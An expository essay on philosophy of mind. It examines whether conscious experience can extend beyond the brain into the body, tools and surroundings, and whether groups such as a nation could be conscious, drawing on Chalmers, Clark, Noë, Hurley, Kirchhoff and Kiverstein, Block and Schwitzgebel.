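Chalmers proposes direct availability, instead of bandwidth, as the requirement for experience. The information must be directly available for "global control", by which he means guiding reasoning and behavior generally. Suppose someone sees a red apple and reaches for it. Information about the apple has to travel to the eye, then to the visual cortex, and then to the parts of the brain that control reaching. The brain processes that go with the experience occur partway along the last stretch, so the information they carry is directly available, while information still in the apple is available only indirectly. If experience requires direct availability, the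 apple can't be part of its physical basis.

Chalmers uses this to explain why Otto's belief can extend into his notebook when his experience can't. Otto reads the address, which makes him conscious of it, and then uses what he is now conscious of to decide where to go. Inga's stored belief also guides her in two steps, since she has to recall the address before she acts on it. Guiding action in two steps is enough for a standing belief, even when the first step is reading, as it is for Otto.

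Chalmers argues that experience differs from belief. Information in a belief can take two steps to control action, and perception can be the first. Information in a conscious experience has to take only one, as when Otto is conscious of the address and this guides his legs. The ink could be part of that experience only if its information were also one step from control, but that information has to pass through Otto's eyes first.

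A device like Diva's passes this test. If surgeons replaced some of the brain tissue on which an experience depends with an external chip that performed the same function, the chip's information could be as directly available as the original tissue's. Vold imagines a similar device called the iCog, which is worn around the ear and takes over from failing neurons through a wire. One version contains silicon chips. Someone who thinks that only living nerve tissue can feel anything would reject that version, so Vold offers another in which the iCog is a clump of neurons connected to the brain by a long nerve fibre, which changes the location of the tissue but not the material.

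Chalmers does not object to this, and it is hard to see why anyone should object to the neuron version merely because of where the neurons are. If such a device worked, the physical basis of experience could extend beyond the skull and skin, because the device would in effect be an outlying piece of brain. The iCog does not support the idea that a notebook or an apple could be part of an experience.

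### What "direct" means

The case against notebooks and apples now depends on the word "direct", and Vold (2017) complains in *Location, location, location* that its meaning is unclear. If it means that nothing stands between a person and the information, then eyes are no more direct than glasses, since both pass on light from a street sign. Chalmers replies that the relevant comparison is between information from the environment, which eyes and glasses both deal with, and information already in the brain.

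Something does not have to be inside the brain to be "direct" in his sense, since a chip on Diva's belt could qualify. By the same reasoning, the retina would not qualify even though it is inside the body, because its signals still have to reach the visual cortex.

"Direct" might still mean "without perception", in which case the argument does assume its conclusion. People who think an apple can be part of the experience of seeing it believe that experience includes the things we perceive, so they have no reason to accept a requirement that rules this out from the start. Clark and Chalmers made a similar complaint in 1998 about critics who dismissed Otto's notebook because he had to perceive it.

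Counting the stages a signal goes through doesn't settle whether access is direct enough. Signals inside the brain also pass through many stages, and Chalmers asks only for "relatively" direct access, without saying how many stages would be too many. A radio link to Diva's chip could involve more stages than a short flash of light to her eye, yet he would accept the radio link.

The contrast between one step and two suggests a more neutral definition, on which information is directly available if it can guide what a person does without first reaching them through some other experience. This definition does not mention the skull or the senses. It excludes the address in Otto's closed notebook, because he has to see the page before he can use the address. However, it does not exclude the page while he is looking at it, because light from the page reaches his eyes and he sees it with no earlier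 experience in between.

Another of Clark's examples, the "memory glasses" that researchers tried out at the MIT Media Lab, shows how the two definitions differ. The glasses help people who have trouble recognising faces by showing them a cue, such as a name. Clark reports in his letter that the cue helps even when it appears too briefly for the wearer to notice. The information comes through the eyes, so it is indirect if "direct" means "without perception". But the wearer doesn't consciously read such a brief cue, so it could be direct in the more neutral sense.

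The neutral definition is therefore too weak to establish Chalmers's conclusion about perceived objects, and the stronger one needs separate support. He could cite the blind woman who saw flashes of light when surgeons stimulated her visual cortex. Her case shows that some visual experience can occur without the earlier stages, but ordinary seeing may still include them.

Vold's own attempt to pass Chalmers's test has a different problem. Vold imagines Olga and Twin Olga, who both have poor eyesight and are the same inside at a given moment. Olga is wearing her glasses and sees clearly, while Twin Olga has yet to put hers on and sees a blur. But the glasses change the light that reaches Olga's eyes, which soon changes her brain activity, and then the twins are no longer the same inside. Before that change, there is no obvious reason to think that Olga sees any better than her twin.

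In *Can Consciousness Extend?* (2020), Vold again argues that extended consciousness follows from the parity argument, and suggests that it could help explain puzzling behavior in some neurological patients and nonhuman animals. One example is the octopus, whose nervous system is spread through its body. But that nervous system is still inside the animal, so the example could show at most that an animal's experience need not depend on a central brain alone.

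Telakivi (2020), in *Extending the Extended Mind*, also argues that anyone who accepts extended thinking has to accept extended experience, though only for tools that meet stricter conditions. The tool must have become part of the bodily point of view from which a person perceives, as a cane can for someone who is blind. A practised user attends to the kerb and hardly notices the cane. If so, the person perceives with the cane, and it would be odd to class it with the kerb as something perceived. Chalmers could reply, as he did about glasses, that the cane's signals still have to travel through the hand to the brain. This reply is consistent, but it again relies on the stronger sense of "direct".

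*On The Possibility of Extended Consciousness* notes that nobody has yet set out sufficient conditions for directness. Chalmers does not regard his argument as decisive, and says that an opponent could deny that experience needs direct availability or claim that some extended processes have it. He offers the argument as an explanation for people who already doubt that experience extends. His main reason for doubting that experience extends is that philosophers have looked for a case as plausible as Otto's in which it does so through perception and action, and none of their candidates has won much support.

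## The view that perception is a loop through body and world

Clark and Chalmers started with memory and later asked whether their argument applied to experience. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosophers Alva Noë and Susan Hurley instead started with perception, arguing that people see and touch things by moving around and registering how their sensations change. If so, the moving body and the things around it might be part of perceptual experience, even if Otto's notebook is not part of his experience.

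### How sensation changes with movement

When you walk towards a door, it fills more of your view. When you turn your head to the left, the whole scene shifts to the right. Shutting your eyes removes the scene but makes no difference to the sound of a radio. O'Regan and Noë use the term "sensorimotor contingencies" for these law-like relations between how a body moves and how its sensory input changes. On their theory, what an experience is like depends on these relations and on the perceiver's practical knowledge of them, so seeing feels different from hearing because movement affects visual and auditory input differently.

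*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of theories of consciousness, illustrates this with a tomato. For Noë, seeing the tomato consists in practical knowledge of how it would look in a different light or from the other side, and how it would feel if you reached for it. A bat would detect the same tomato through echoes that change with its wingbeats and the rate of its calls, and its experience would differ from ours because it moves and senses differently. A more familiar account would be that people see a tomato when the brain builds an internal representation of its colour, shape and position.

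Clark notes that this theory depends more on the know-how than on the movement itself. An obvious reply is that the brain could store the know-how.

Noë also argues from the limits of the eye. People pick up colour and fine detail well only in a small central part of their view, yet the whole scene seems coloured and detailed. Noë thinks the detail at the edges is present "virtually", like a file on a remote server, because a quick eye movement can fetch it. Clark finds this plausible but replies that detail you could fetch is only a potential experience, whereas the dispute is about the physical basis of the experience you are having now. Noë answers that even the patch of a shirt you are looking at directly has parts you must attend to in turn, so experience is virtual "all the way in". Clark finds this obscure. At most it seems to show that seeing takes time, which is also true of brain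 activity.

### Seeing through the skin

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from blind people who received camera images through their skin. In experiments pioneered by the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita, they wore a camera on the head or shoulder, and a device turned its images into patterns of vibration on the back, abdomen or thigh. Later versions used a small electrical pad on the tongue.

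Control of the camera mattered. Wheeler reports that people who moved the camera themselves, or moved their bodies with it, soon learned to judge the number, position and relative size of objects in front of them. They could also reach out and pick things up, and they noticed when one object partly hid another or when something loomed towards them. Some who used the tongue pad reported the waterfall illusion, in which a still scene seems to drift after one has watched steady motion.

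According to Clark, the feeling of touch faded with practice, and users would duck when someone threw a ball at their heads. The experience began to resemble vision only as they learned how moving the camera changed the pattern on their skin. Other devices turn camera images into sound, for example by using pitch to show how high up something is, and people have learned to locate objects and recognise their shapes with these too.

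Whether the users literally see is controversial. Some blind users of such devices have reported flashes of light, but Wheeler points out that Noë needs only the weaker claim that the experience is no longer just one of touch. That claim seems reasonable, because people normally use touch to perceive things in contact with their skin, and these users perceived things at a distance.

Noë argues that the blind users' experience changed although their brains had not been rewired. He contrasts them with newborn ferrets that came to see using brain areas that normally handle hearing, after researchers connected their eyes to those areas. The users were mostly adults, whose brains are much less flexible, and they adapted too quickly for rewiring on that scale. Noë concludes that the explanation must include the camera and the world it was pointed at.

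Wheeler replies that brain activity can change a great deal while the wiring stays the same. Artificial neural networks can switch abruptly to a different pattern of activity with no change in their connections, and they then behave very differently. The part of the brain that handles touch might do something similar after practice with the camera. Noë has therefore ruled out only rewiring, which is one of the brain changes that could explain the new experience.

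Clark objects that moving the camera may only train the brain. A child may need a parent's hand on the saddle to learn to ride a bicycle, but the hand is not part of the riding that comes later. Similarly, moving the camera might adjust the brain until the right neural activity is enough by itself for the quasi-visual experience. This is compatible with the studies, which show that controlling the camera matters for learning.

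One could test trained users who keep still while someone else moves the camera. If their experience stayed quasi-visual, they would evidently not need to control the camera at that moment. If they went back to feeling a buzzing on the skin, Clark's suggestion that movement only trains the brain would look weaker, though he could still say that a person's own movements cause the right brain activity without being part of the experience.

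Hurley and Noë have a subtler version of the argument. Even if brain activity is sufficient after training, they ask why it goes with an experience like seeing rather than one like touch. They answer that ordinary vision and vision through the skin share a pattern in which sensation changes with movement, even though they may use different parts of the brain. Clark replies that an account restricted to the brain can also explain why people report looming objects and duck. He adds that neither account explains why seeing feels the way it does, which Hurley and Noë admit.

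Even if Hurley and Noë have the better explanation, it would not show where the mechanisms that produce experience are. One thing can explain another without being part of it, as the shape of a lock explains the shape of its key.

Hurley also questioned why the view that experience depends on the brain alone should be the default. Many people think nobody understands how any physical process could produce experience, yet feel sure that if one does, it must be in the brain. Hurley found these attitudes hard to combine, because someone who has no idea how neurons produce experience is in a poor position to say that nothing else could contribute. Wheeler agrees that, for this reason, the brain-only view should not be the default. But he adds that the argument doesn't support the opposite view, since nobody understands how a loop through the world would produce experience either.

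### Two people reaching for a ball

Clark thinks only one argument of this kind for extended consciousness is promising. He calls it the argument from "dynamic entanglement plus unique temporal signature". It comes from Hurley's 1998 book *Consciousness in Action* and has two steps.

According to the step about entanglement, sensing, thinking and acting happen together, rather than the senses delivering information, the brain working on it and the muscles then carrying out the result. When someone runs to catch a ball, for example, each stride changes how the ball looks, which affects the next stride. Researchers who model such behavior mathematically often have to treat the person and the surroundings as one system, because describing each separately doesn't account for what happens. This might show that some thinking extends into the world, but it doesn't yet concern experience.

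The step about temporal signature is supposed to close that gap. Facchin and Negro (2023), in *Predictive processing and extended consciousness*, give a simplified version of Hurley's example. Two physically identical people are in identical white rooms, each with a black ball on the right, and have the same brain activity and experience. Then someone moves the second person's ball to the left and puts lenses in that person's eyes that swap left and right. The ball still seems to be on the right, so as long as the two people only look, their brain activity and experiences still match.

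Then both reach to the right. The first person touches the ball, and the second touches nothing. The signals from their hands now differ, so their brain activity and experiences diverge. To make the second person's experience unfold like the first's, someone would have to remove the lenses and put the ball back. Hurley concludes that when people interact with their surroundings, one cannot duplicate the course of their experience without duplicating the relevant surroundings. She also holds that whatever must be in place for an experience to occur is part of its physical basis. The ball would then be part of the experience of reaching for and touching it.

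As with Vold's twins and their glasses, the two people's brains begin to differ as soon as their experiences do. A defender of the brain-only view can say that the ball matters because it affects the brain. Clark imagines a freak accident that puts a second brain through the same states in the same order without any ball. If that brain would have the same experience, the ball was only a cause of the experience, not part of it.

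Hurley would not accept such an accident as evidence. Perhaps some sequences of brain activity cannot occur in nature without the right surroundings. Noë suggests that rolling a liquid across the tongue may be the only biologically possible way to experience the exact flavour of a wine. Clark compares the brain in such cases to an orchestra that can play in a certain way only under its conductor. He also points out that a television picture depends from moment to moment on the incoming signal, yet nobody thinks the transmitter is part of the set. So even if an experience cannot occur without the body and its surroundings, they may be causes of the experience rather than parts of it.

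Clark does not think a brain in a vat would settle whether the body and surroundings are part of perception. If a brain lost area MT, which is involved in seeing motion, and a vat did MT's work instead, the brain would still see motion, but we would not conclude that MT plays no part when other people see motion. Similarly, a vat that did the work of a person's body and surroundings would not show that they play no part in ordinary perception. Clark does not think dreams settle the question either. They show that some experience can occur without the usual involvement of the world, but some experience also occurs without the brain areas for hearing, and those areas may still be part of the experience of listening to music.

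### Whether the body is too slow

Clark tries to resolve this stalemate by arguing that the body is too slow to take part in experience. With this argument, he could explain why the boundary should fall at the edge of the nervous system instead of assuming that it does.

He takes the idea from the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, who describes the body as a low-pass filter, which lets slow signals through and blocks or weakens fast ones. A wall does this to sound, which is why you hear mostly the bass when someone plays music next door. Muscles likewise cannot follow every rapid fluctuation in the brain.

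Some theories hold that the brain combines information, such as an object's colour and shape, into a single experience through the precisely timed firing of separate groups of neurons. Other researchers link this synchrony to attention, which might let information from the senses into working memory. If experience requires coordination this fast, a moving hand could influence the process but not take part in it. The same would be true of a ball that can affect the brain only through the hand.

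This objection would not count against extended thinking. Clark holds that gestures can be part of how people reason, because a slow movement can help solve a problem alongside faster activity in the brain. On his view, any experience the person had meanwhile would still depend only on the brain. Pepper (2014), in *Do Sensorimotor Dynamics Extend the Conscious Mind?*, argues that this combination is untenable and that someone who accepts extended thinking should accept extended experience too. But if experience needs fast coordination and reasoning does not, Clark has a reason to treat them differently.

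The objection is weakest in its claim that experience needs such precise timing. Clark presents it as conditional on theories that require this precision. Even on those theories, not every part of the physical basis may have to be fast, because a process with some rapid steps can also have slow ones. Evidence that interacting people's brain activity can synchronise may also be relevant.

Clark limits the conclusion to ordinary human beings "circa 2009". He allows that a fast enough connection between brain and machine might one day enlarge the physical basis of experience. On his argument, the boundary therefore depends on how quickly things can interact, and the skull matters only because most of the fast connections are inside it.

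### Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's movable boundary

The philosophers Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein revived Hurley's argument in their 2019 book *Extended Consciousness and Predictive Processing*. In *The Boundaries of the Conscious Mind*, a blog post about the book, they ask why the skin and skull should be what Hurley called a "magical membrane", with special powers to produce consciousness. Their answer draws on predictive processing, a theory of the brain that at first seems to favor their opponents.

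The theory, predictive processing, holds that the brain's main task is to reduce prediction error, the mismatch between the sensory input a system expects and the input it receives. If you expect coffee and taste tea, you can reduce the error by changing your mind about what is in the cup. You can also reduce error by acting. On this theory, you reach for the cup by predicting how the movement will feel and then moving to make the prediction come true. Researchers call this active inference.

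If the brain predicts the effects of movement, it seems to contain the know-how that Noë located in the whole loop. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein reply that a living thing cannot keep prediction error low for long just by revising its expectations, because it also has to act, which requires a body and suitable surroundings.

They use the idea of a Markov blanket to say where the resulting system ends. A Markov blanket is a statistical boundary between a system and its surroundings. It consists of sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the inside of the system, and active states, through which the inside affects the surroundings. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. If I stands for the internal states, E for the external states and B for the blanket, then:

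P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) × P(E | B)

Sensory states are like the letters that reach a clerk in a sealed room who deals with the town only by letter, and active states are like the letters the clerk sends. Someone who had all the letters would learn nothing more about the clerk by investigating the town.

Blankets can also be nested. A wolf's cell has one, and so do the wolf and its pack. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy places the blanket that matters for the mind around the central nervous system. Everything outside it, including other people, is then a hidden cause whose nature the brain has to infer.

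In *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, another post about the book, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein put the boundary around the whole animal instead, because the whole animal keeps prediction error low in the long run. They think the boundary can also move further out. A spider builds and repairs its web, which extends the surface through which the spider senses prey. The spider and the web work together to catch food, so one can draw the blanket around both. They say the same of Otto and his notebook, because without the notebook his expectations would keep turning out wrong.

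Kirchhoff and Kiverstein also borrow an example from Clark's later work. When a caterpillar makes a cocoon and changes into an adult insect, the boundary between the animal and its surroundings changes too. They take this to show that a boundary can shift during a creature's life. If a person and an object affect each other closely enough and together keep prediction error low, they form a larger system with its own wider blanket, which then marks the boundary of the mind.

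The spider and its web may well form one system for catching flies, but this does not show that the web is part of what the spider feels, if it feels anything. Single cells have Markov blankets too, so a blanket is not enough for experience. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein therefore add that a conscious system must be "temporally thick", meaning roughly that its model of the world must span long stretches of time.

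### Culture shock and the parts of a process

In *Attuning to the World* (2020), Kirchhoff and Kiverstein apply the argument to the feeling of being at home in a familiar culture, which people mostly notice when they lose it. The writer Eva Hoffman moved with her family from Poland to Vancouver when she was thirteen. She later described how, after three nights there, she woke from a dream with the sense that she did not really exist.

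Kirchhoff and Kiverstein describe Eva's experience as a gap between the expectations she had formed in Poland and the way people behaved in Canada. They quantify this gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Since the divergence compares something in Eva with something in her surroundings, they argue that her brain alone could not constitute the experience.

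Critics would say that Polish and Canadian customs caused her distress but were not part of it. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein think this reply relies on a mistaken contrast, in which causes operate over time but the parts of a thing must all exist at the same moment. That may be true of a statue, but they argue that experience is a process, and that the parts of a process can be spread over time.

Music illustrates what Kirchhoff and Kiverstein mean. The opening notes of a tune are part of it, although they have died away by the time the last note sounds. The composer's piano lessons also came earlier and helped shape the tune, but they are not part of it. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein still have to show that Eva's childhood in Poland is more like the opening notes than the piano lessons.

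The measure does not show this either. Eva's expectations already differed from Canadian customs before she reached Vancouver, but her distress seems to depend on the differences that affected her after she arrived. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein could agree, since they say the feeling depends on continuing interaction with a culture, but the critic can describe that interaction as a cause of the feeling.

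### How far consciousness would spread

Facchin and Negro make three main criticisms. One is that cultural practices don't seem to be external machinery. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein had cited an experiment by the psychologist Guillaume Thierry and colleagues, who recorded brain activity in Greek and English speakers. Participants watched a series of coloured squares and pressed a button whenever a circle appeared. Greek has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and only the Greek speakers' early visual responses distinguished the two shades.

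The experiment suggests that language affects how the brain processes colour. However, Thierry and colleagues described the effect as unconscious, so it may not have changed what anyone experienced. The shapes also appeared every 800 milliseconds whatever the participants did, so there was no loop between the participants and the screen. Facchin and Negro compare cultural skill to weightlifting. A weightlifter needs barbells to become and stay strong, but the strength is in the lifter's body.

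Another criticism concerns the wider blanket. When two people interact, they predict each other's behavior and tend to synchronize their movements. Computer simulations suggest that such systems form a larger system with its own blanket, as long as they share some expectations. A job applicant and an interviewer might then be part of the machinery of each other's experience. Facchin and Negro apply a rough test from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, by which a system is temporally thicker the longer it takes to return to an earlier state, as a person does at each birthday party. A job interview normally happens once, so the applicant and interviewer never return to it, and together they are not temporally thick. Facchin and Negro conclude that Kirchhoff and Kiverstein must give up either their rule for drawing the boundary or the requirement of temporal thickness.

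It might be possible to keep both by counting a wider blanket only if the system inside it is temporally thick. This would exclude the job interview, but on Friston's test it might include a group of friends who meet for the same dinner every year. It is hard to believe that the dinner makes them part of each other's experience.

Facchin and Negro's most important criticism is that Hurley's argument would count far too many things as part of experience. They imagine two identical people in identical rooms, each playing with a ball, but with the oxygen removed from one room. One person experiences playing with a ball, and the other experiences choking. Restoring the oxygen would make their experiences match, so by Hurley's reasoning the oxygen is part of the experience of playing with the ball. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein do not want to accept this conclusion.

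They could answer that oxygen is a general condition for being conscious, whereas the ball affects this particular experience. But Facchin and Negro also vary the light bulbs, the colour of the walls and one person's clothing. The colour of the walls and a suit of medieval armour affect particular experiences too.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein have proposed two tests to limit what counts as part of the machinery of consciousness. An object passes the first if changing it would change how far a person's expectations depart from the actual causes of their sensations, and so change the experience. Facchin and Negro reply that nearly anything a person perceives would pass, even if the person sat still and had no loop with it. An object passes the second test if it helps keep prediction error low over time. Clothes would pass, because people expect their body temperature to stay at about 36.6°C and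 a sweater helps keep it there in winter. The second test would therefore count the sweater as part of the machinery of consciousness.

In their reply, *Commentary on "Predictive Processing and Extended Consciousness"* (2023), Kiverstein and Kirchhoff conclude that the challenges "pose no problems" for the arguments in their book. But the sweater still seems to be a problem for the test about prediction error. They would need a way to distinguish the sweater from the ball that doesn't depend on already knowing which is part of experience.

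Chandaria and colleagues raise the same worry on a larger scale. The ball reflects light from a lamp, the lamp draws power from a distant generator, and such chains of causes have no obvious end. They ask whether consciousness, if it depends on the whole system of organism and environment, also depends on the state of the entire universe. Their answer is "perhaps", but they think an organism's abilities set a more meaningful boundary. The environment that matters is its *Umwelt*, the part of the world it can sense and act on in ways that mean something to it.

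This would leave out the generator and probably the oxygen, which people breathe without perceiving it. The painted wall and the sweater would remain, and because people can see the stars, the boundary could still be very far away. Chandaria and colleagues add that other people make up part of the human *Umwelt*. Anyone who uses the *Umwelt* to mark the limits of experience must accept that the person across the table can be part of their own experience, or explain what excludes the person but not the ball.

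## The view that whole groups can be conscious

A group would be conscious only if it had experiences of its own, in addition to those of its members. If the person across the table were part of your experience, the experience would still be yours, so this alone would not make the two of you a conscious group. Much of the recent debate about whether groups can have experiences goes back to a thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1978 as an objection to functionalism.

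### The nation that imitates a brain

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does in a system. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* starts with a simple version of the theory, which describes a mind by a table of rules of the form "if the system is in state S and receives input I, it produces output O and goes into state S′". His example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its first state, a dime buys a Coke and a nickel puts the machine into its second state. In the second state, a nickel buys a Coke, a dime buys a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to its first state. The table doesn't specify what the machine is made of. No functionalist thinks that a Coke machine wants nickels, but on this version of the theory, anything that follows a large enough table of the right kind has a mind.

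Block then imagines that the government of China persuades its billion citizens to follow, for one hour, the table that describes you. Satellites display a symbol for the system's current state, and two-way radios connect the citizens to an artificial body that looks like yours. Each citizen has a very simple task. When their assigned symbol is showing and their assigned signal arrives from the body, they send a signal back and change the symbol. Together, the nation and the body now have the same functional organisation as you, so a functionalist seems committed to saying that this system has experiences like yours. Block thinks it is at least seriously doubtful that the system has any experiences at all.

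He considers the objection that a billion people with radios would work too slowly. He replies that we might one day meet intelligent beings with whom we could communicate only through time-lapse photography, and their slowness would not show that they had no minds. He also admits that a "hunk of quivering gray stuff" seems no more likely to produce experience than a crowd of people does, but we know from our own case that brains can do it. The artificial body's winces would not be good evidence of pain either, since its designers built it to wince as we do.

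Block would reject a doctrine for having an absurd consequence only if there is no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine.

Defenders of group consciousness agree that functionalism implies that a nation could be conscious, and they accept this conclusion rather than reject functionalism. According to Schwitzgebel, the philosophers William Lycan, D. H. M. Brooks and Bryce Huebner all allow that a suitably organised group could be conscious. Brooks's example is "Brain City", where people copy the whole neuronal structure of a brain. None of the three extends the conclusion to a group that actually exists, but Schwitzgebel extends it to a real country, which nobody organised to imitate a brain. If his argument works, it also provides the independent reason to believe that a group can be conscious that Block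 said was missing.

### Rabbits, squid and insects

Schwitzgebel's argument takes materialism for granted. It has four premises:

1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens that behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if they had scattered bodies or had colonies of insects for brains.
3. Nothing principled separates such aliens from a group of people spread across a country.
4. The United States has the features that materialists think make rabbits and aliens conscious.

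He concludes that if materialism is true, the United States probably has a stream of experience of its own.

Most materialists think that rabbits feel pain and probably fear, because rabbits are so similar to us biologically. If an animal with a rabbit's intelligence can be conscious, a country does not have to be very intelligent to be conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports the premise about aliens with two invented species. The "Sirian supersquids" are as intelligent as humans and have a thousand tentacles, which contain most of the brain. Their nerves carry light instead of slow electrochemical signals. A supersquid can detach its limbs and send them across the sea, and the limbs keep exchanging light signals, so its thinking stays as unified as before. Supersquids write about their dreams and emotions, and some of their philosophers doubt that creatures with chemical nerves could be conscious.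 Schwitzgebel thinks it would be prejudice to deny them experience because water separates their parts, and he calls this "contiguism".

The imaginary "Antarean antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but they learn our languages, take jobs and run for office. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects, each with its own senses and nervous system. The insects' interactions produce all of the anthead's behavior. An anthead can love Shakespeare even though none of its insects knows who Shakespeare was. If we had lived alongside antheads for years and then found out about the insects, it would seem unreasonable to conclude that the antheads had never felt anything.

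Block had considered a similar case, in which X-rays show that his own head is full of trained fleas. He replied that assuming he would still have experiences means assuming that a creature with fleas for a brain can have them, which he doubts. He could say the same about the antheads. But they are not imitating anyone, so one of his reasons for doubting that the Chinese system has experiences doesn't apply to them.

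Schwitzgebel has since defended the premise about aliens in more detail with the philosopher Jeremy Pober. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, they argue that humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious if equally sophisticated beings elsewhere were not. They do not extend this reasoning to things designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness.

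In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel put rough numbers on the argument. They assume only one technological civilisation for every billion galaxies, which still gives about a thousand in the observable universe. These species would probably differ in basic chemistry, and they suppose that at least 20% of the species are conscious.

This is good support for the claim that some aliens are conscious, but the argument about the United States needs more. A critic could accept that two hundred species are conscious and deny that the antheads would be among them, since having insects for a brain is a bigger difference than having unfamiliar chemistry. Pober and Schwitzgebel would ask what the antheads cannot do as a result, because they think any line between conscious and nonconscious species should match some important difference in how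 those species function.

To connect the aliens with groups, Schwitzgebel imagines the "squidbits", which are about as intelligent as rabbits and can also detach their limbs. Over many generations the central body shrinks until it does little except produce new limbs, which increasingly feed and look after themselves. Visiting entomologists start calling the central bodies "queens". Later the limbs start hiding inside a brainless, walking hive. The result looks much like an anthead, and it is hard to say when one animal became a group of animals.

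Gradual change between two cases does not prove that they are alike, since day also turns gradually into night. But it is a problem for anyone who thinks both that only individuals can be conscious and that there is always a fact about what counts as an individual. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes another intermediate case, an "ancillary mind" that is neither clearly one subject nor clearly many.

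### Testing the United States

Schwitzgebel asks what materialists think is special about brains, then looks for the same features in the United States. He means the country as a concrete thing, spread out in space, with people among its parts. He suggests taking the view of a planet-sized alien, who might see a single creature that eats bananas and has touched the moon.

Schwitzgebel doubts that a country must be an organism to be conscious, because an android or a god might be conscious without being an organism in the biological sense. He also thinks a country comes close to being an organism. Farmers feed people who don't farm, doctors treat other members and soldiers defend them. Countries can even reproduce by splitting, as Great Britain did when it produced the United States, which nearly split in the 1860s.

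One feature that materialists emphasise is the sheer amount of information that brains exchange. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. The United States has only about 3 × 10⁸ people, but each of their eyes has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, and much of what people see is the work of other people. Schwitzgebel counts one three-hundredth of this visual stimulation as communication between people:

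3 × 10⁸ people × 10⁸ cells × 1/300 = 10¹⁴

Schwitzgebel's comparison between communication in a group and in a brain relies on a broad definition of communication, which could include seeing a wall that somebody once painted. Attention also filters out most of what reaches the eye, though he notes that many signals between neurons go no further either. He doesn't need the group to match a human brain exactly, because a mouse has fewer than 10⁸ neurons and is presumably conscious. He also agrees that exchanging a large amount of information is not enough for consciousness, since a huge download would not be conscious.

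The information must also guide flexible, goal-directed behavior. Schwitzgebel points out that the United States expanded west as its population grew, responded to the attacks of September 11 at many levels and watches space for dangerous asteroids. Its army goes around mountains instead of walking into them. He thinks this is at least as intelligent as what a small mammal does. Most of his examples are actions of the government or the armed forces, so they may be better evidence for a conscious government, which would still be a conscious group, than for a conscious country of 300 million people.

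Self-monitoring is another common requirement for consciousness. The Census Bureau counts the population, the Pentagon keeps track of its own actions, and the State Department tells other countries where the United States stands. Like a person, the country can easily report some of its internal states, such as who won the last election, but not others, such as how many foreign spies work in the CIA. But a conscious person has to read a census table before it informs anyone, whereas a rabbit's brain, as far as anyone knows, involves no such reader.

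Some materialists add that a system's internal states have meaning only if the system has the right kind of history. They imagine "Swampman", a copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, and they deny that the sounds it makes mean anything. The United States easily meets this condition because it has interacted with its surroundings and with other countries for centuries.

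Schwitzgebel has a good case that the United States meets these requirements as materialists usually state them, but a more detailed theory might exclude it. He tried to apply the theories of Daniel Dennett, Fred Dretske, Nicholas Humphrey and Giulio Tononi, and thought that anyone who accepts one of them should also accept that the United States is conscious. All four disagreed in correspondence. His blog post *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers* (2014) reports that about half of the other prominent materialists who replied to him did not rule the idea out.

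### Looking for something the country lacks

Clark's argument about timing suggests one difference between a brain and a country. If experience needs very fast coordination between neurons, then people who communicate by speech and email are much too slow. Schwitzgebel replies that planet-sized aliens might think as well as we do even if their internal signals took hours to arrive. Anyone who makes speed a universal requirement has to say that these aliens feel nothing, whatever they tell us. Clark avoids this conclusion because he made the claim only about present-day humans, but a claim that limited doesn't settle whether a country could be conscious.

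Dretske objected that the country's representations depend on the minds of other beings. A column of mercury represents temperature because people use it as a thermometer, but that doesn't make the mercury conscious. But the people who use a thermometer are outside it, while citizens are parts of their country. Schwitzgebel thinks citizens are more like the insects inside an anthead, and that if Dretske applied his rule to internal parts, he would have to deny that antheads have experiences too.

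Dennett objected that calling the United States conscious is misleading, because its behavior is poorer than a person's and its internal organization is so different. Schwitzgebel rejects this. He thinks the country probably does more things than any person, and that anyone who makes consciousness depend on fine details of internal organization risks denying it to the supersquids and antheads as well. He concedes only that we should be careful about what we infer. A country's anger, if it has any, need not resemble ours, since a country has no blood to rush to its head. He also doesn't claim to know what enforcing an embargo would feel like to a country.

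Chalmers made the most promising suggestion, though he did not endorse it. He proposed that the country's abilities might come mainly from the abilities of individual people and only slightly from how those people interact. Suppose an anthead had two intelligent little people in its hump, who steered the animal and talked to each other. We could explain nearly everything the animal did by what they thought, and it would be natural to deny that it had a mind of its own.

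Schwitzgebel answers that two people chatting are a poor model for 300 million people who exchange enormous amounts of information. He also points out that specialised parts of a rabbit's brain may do most of the processing needed to spot a snake before passing on the result. If abilities that come from subsystems don't count toward consciousness, the rabbit might not be conscious either. This is a fair reply to the suggestion as it stands, but unlike the people in a country, the subsystems in a rabbit's brain are presumably not conscious.

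### Conscious wholes with conscious parts

Hilary Putnam had already tried to exclude such cases in the 1960s. He stipulated that an organism that feels pain cannot consist of parts that each have the functional organisation needed to feel pain. He wanted to rule out swarms of bees, but gave no further argument. Schwitzgebel calls such rules "anti-nesting principles". The exclusion rule in Tononi's integrated information theory is another such principle.

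The rule would have helped functionalists answer Block's example, but Block showed that it is hard to state. If Putnam means that a conscious being cannot divide entirely into conscious parts, the rule does not exclude the Chinese system, because that system includes an unconscious artificial body. If he means that a conscious being can have no conscious parts, then under the rule a pregnant woman or someone with a sentient parasite might not feel pain.

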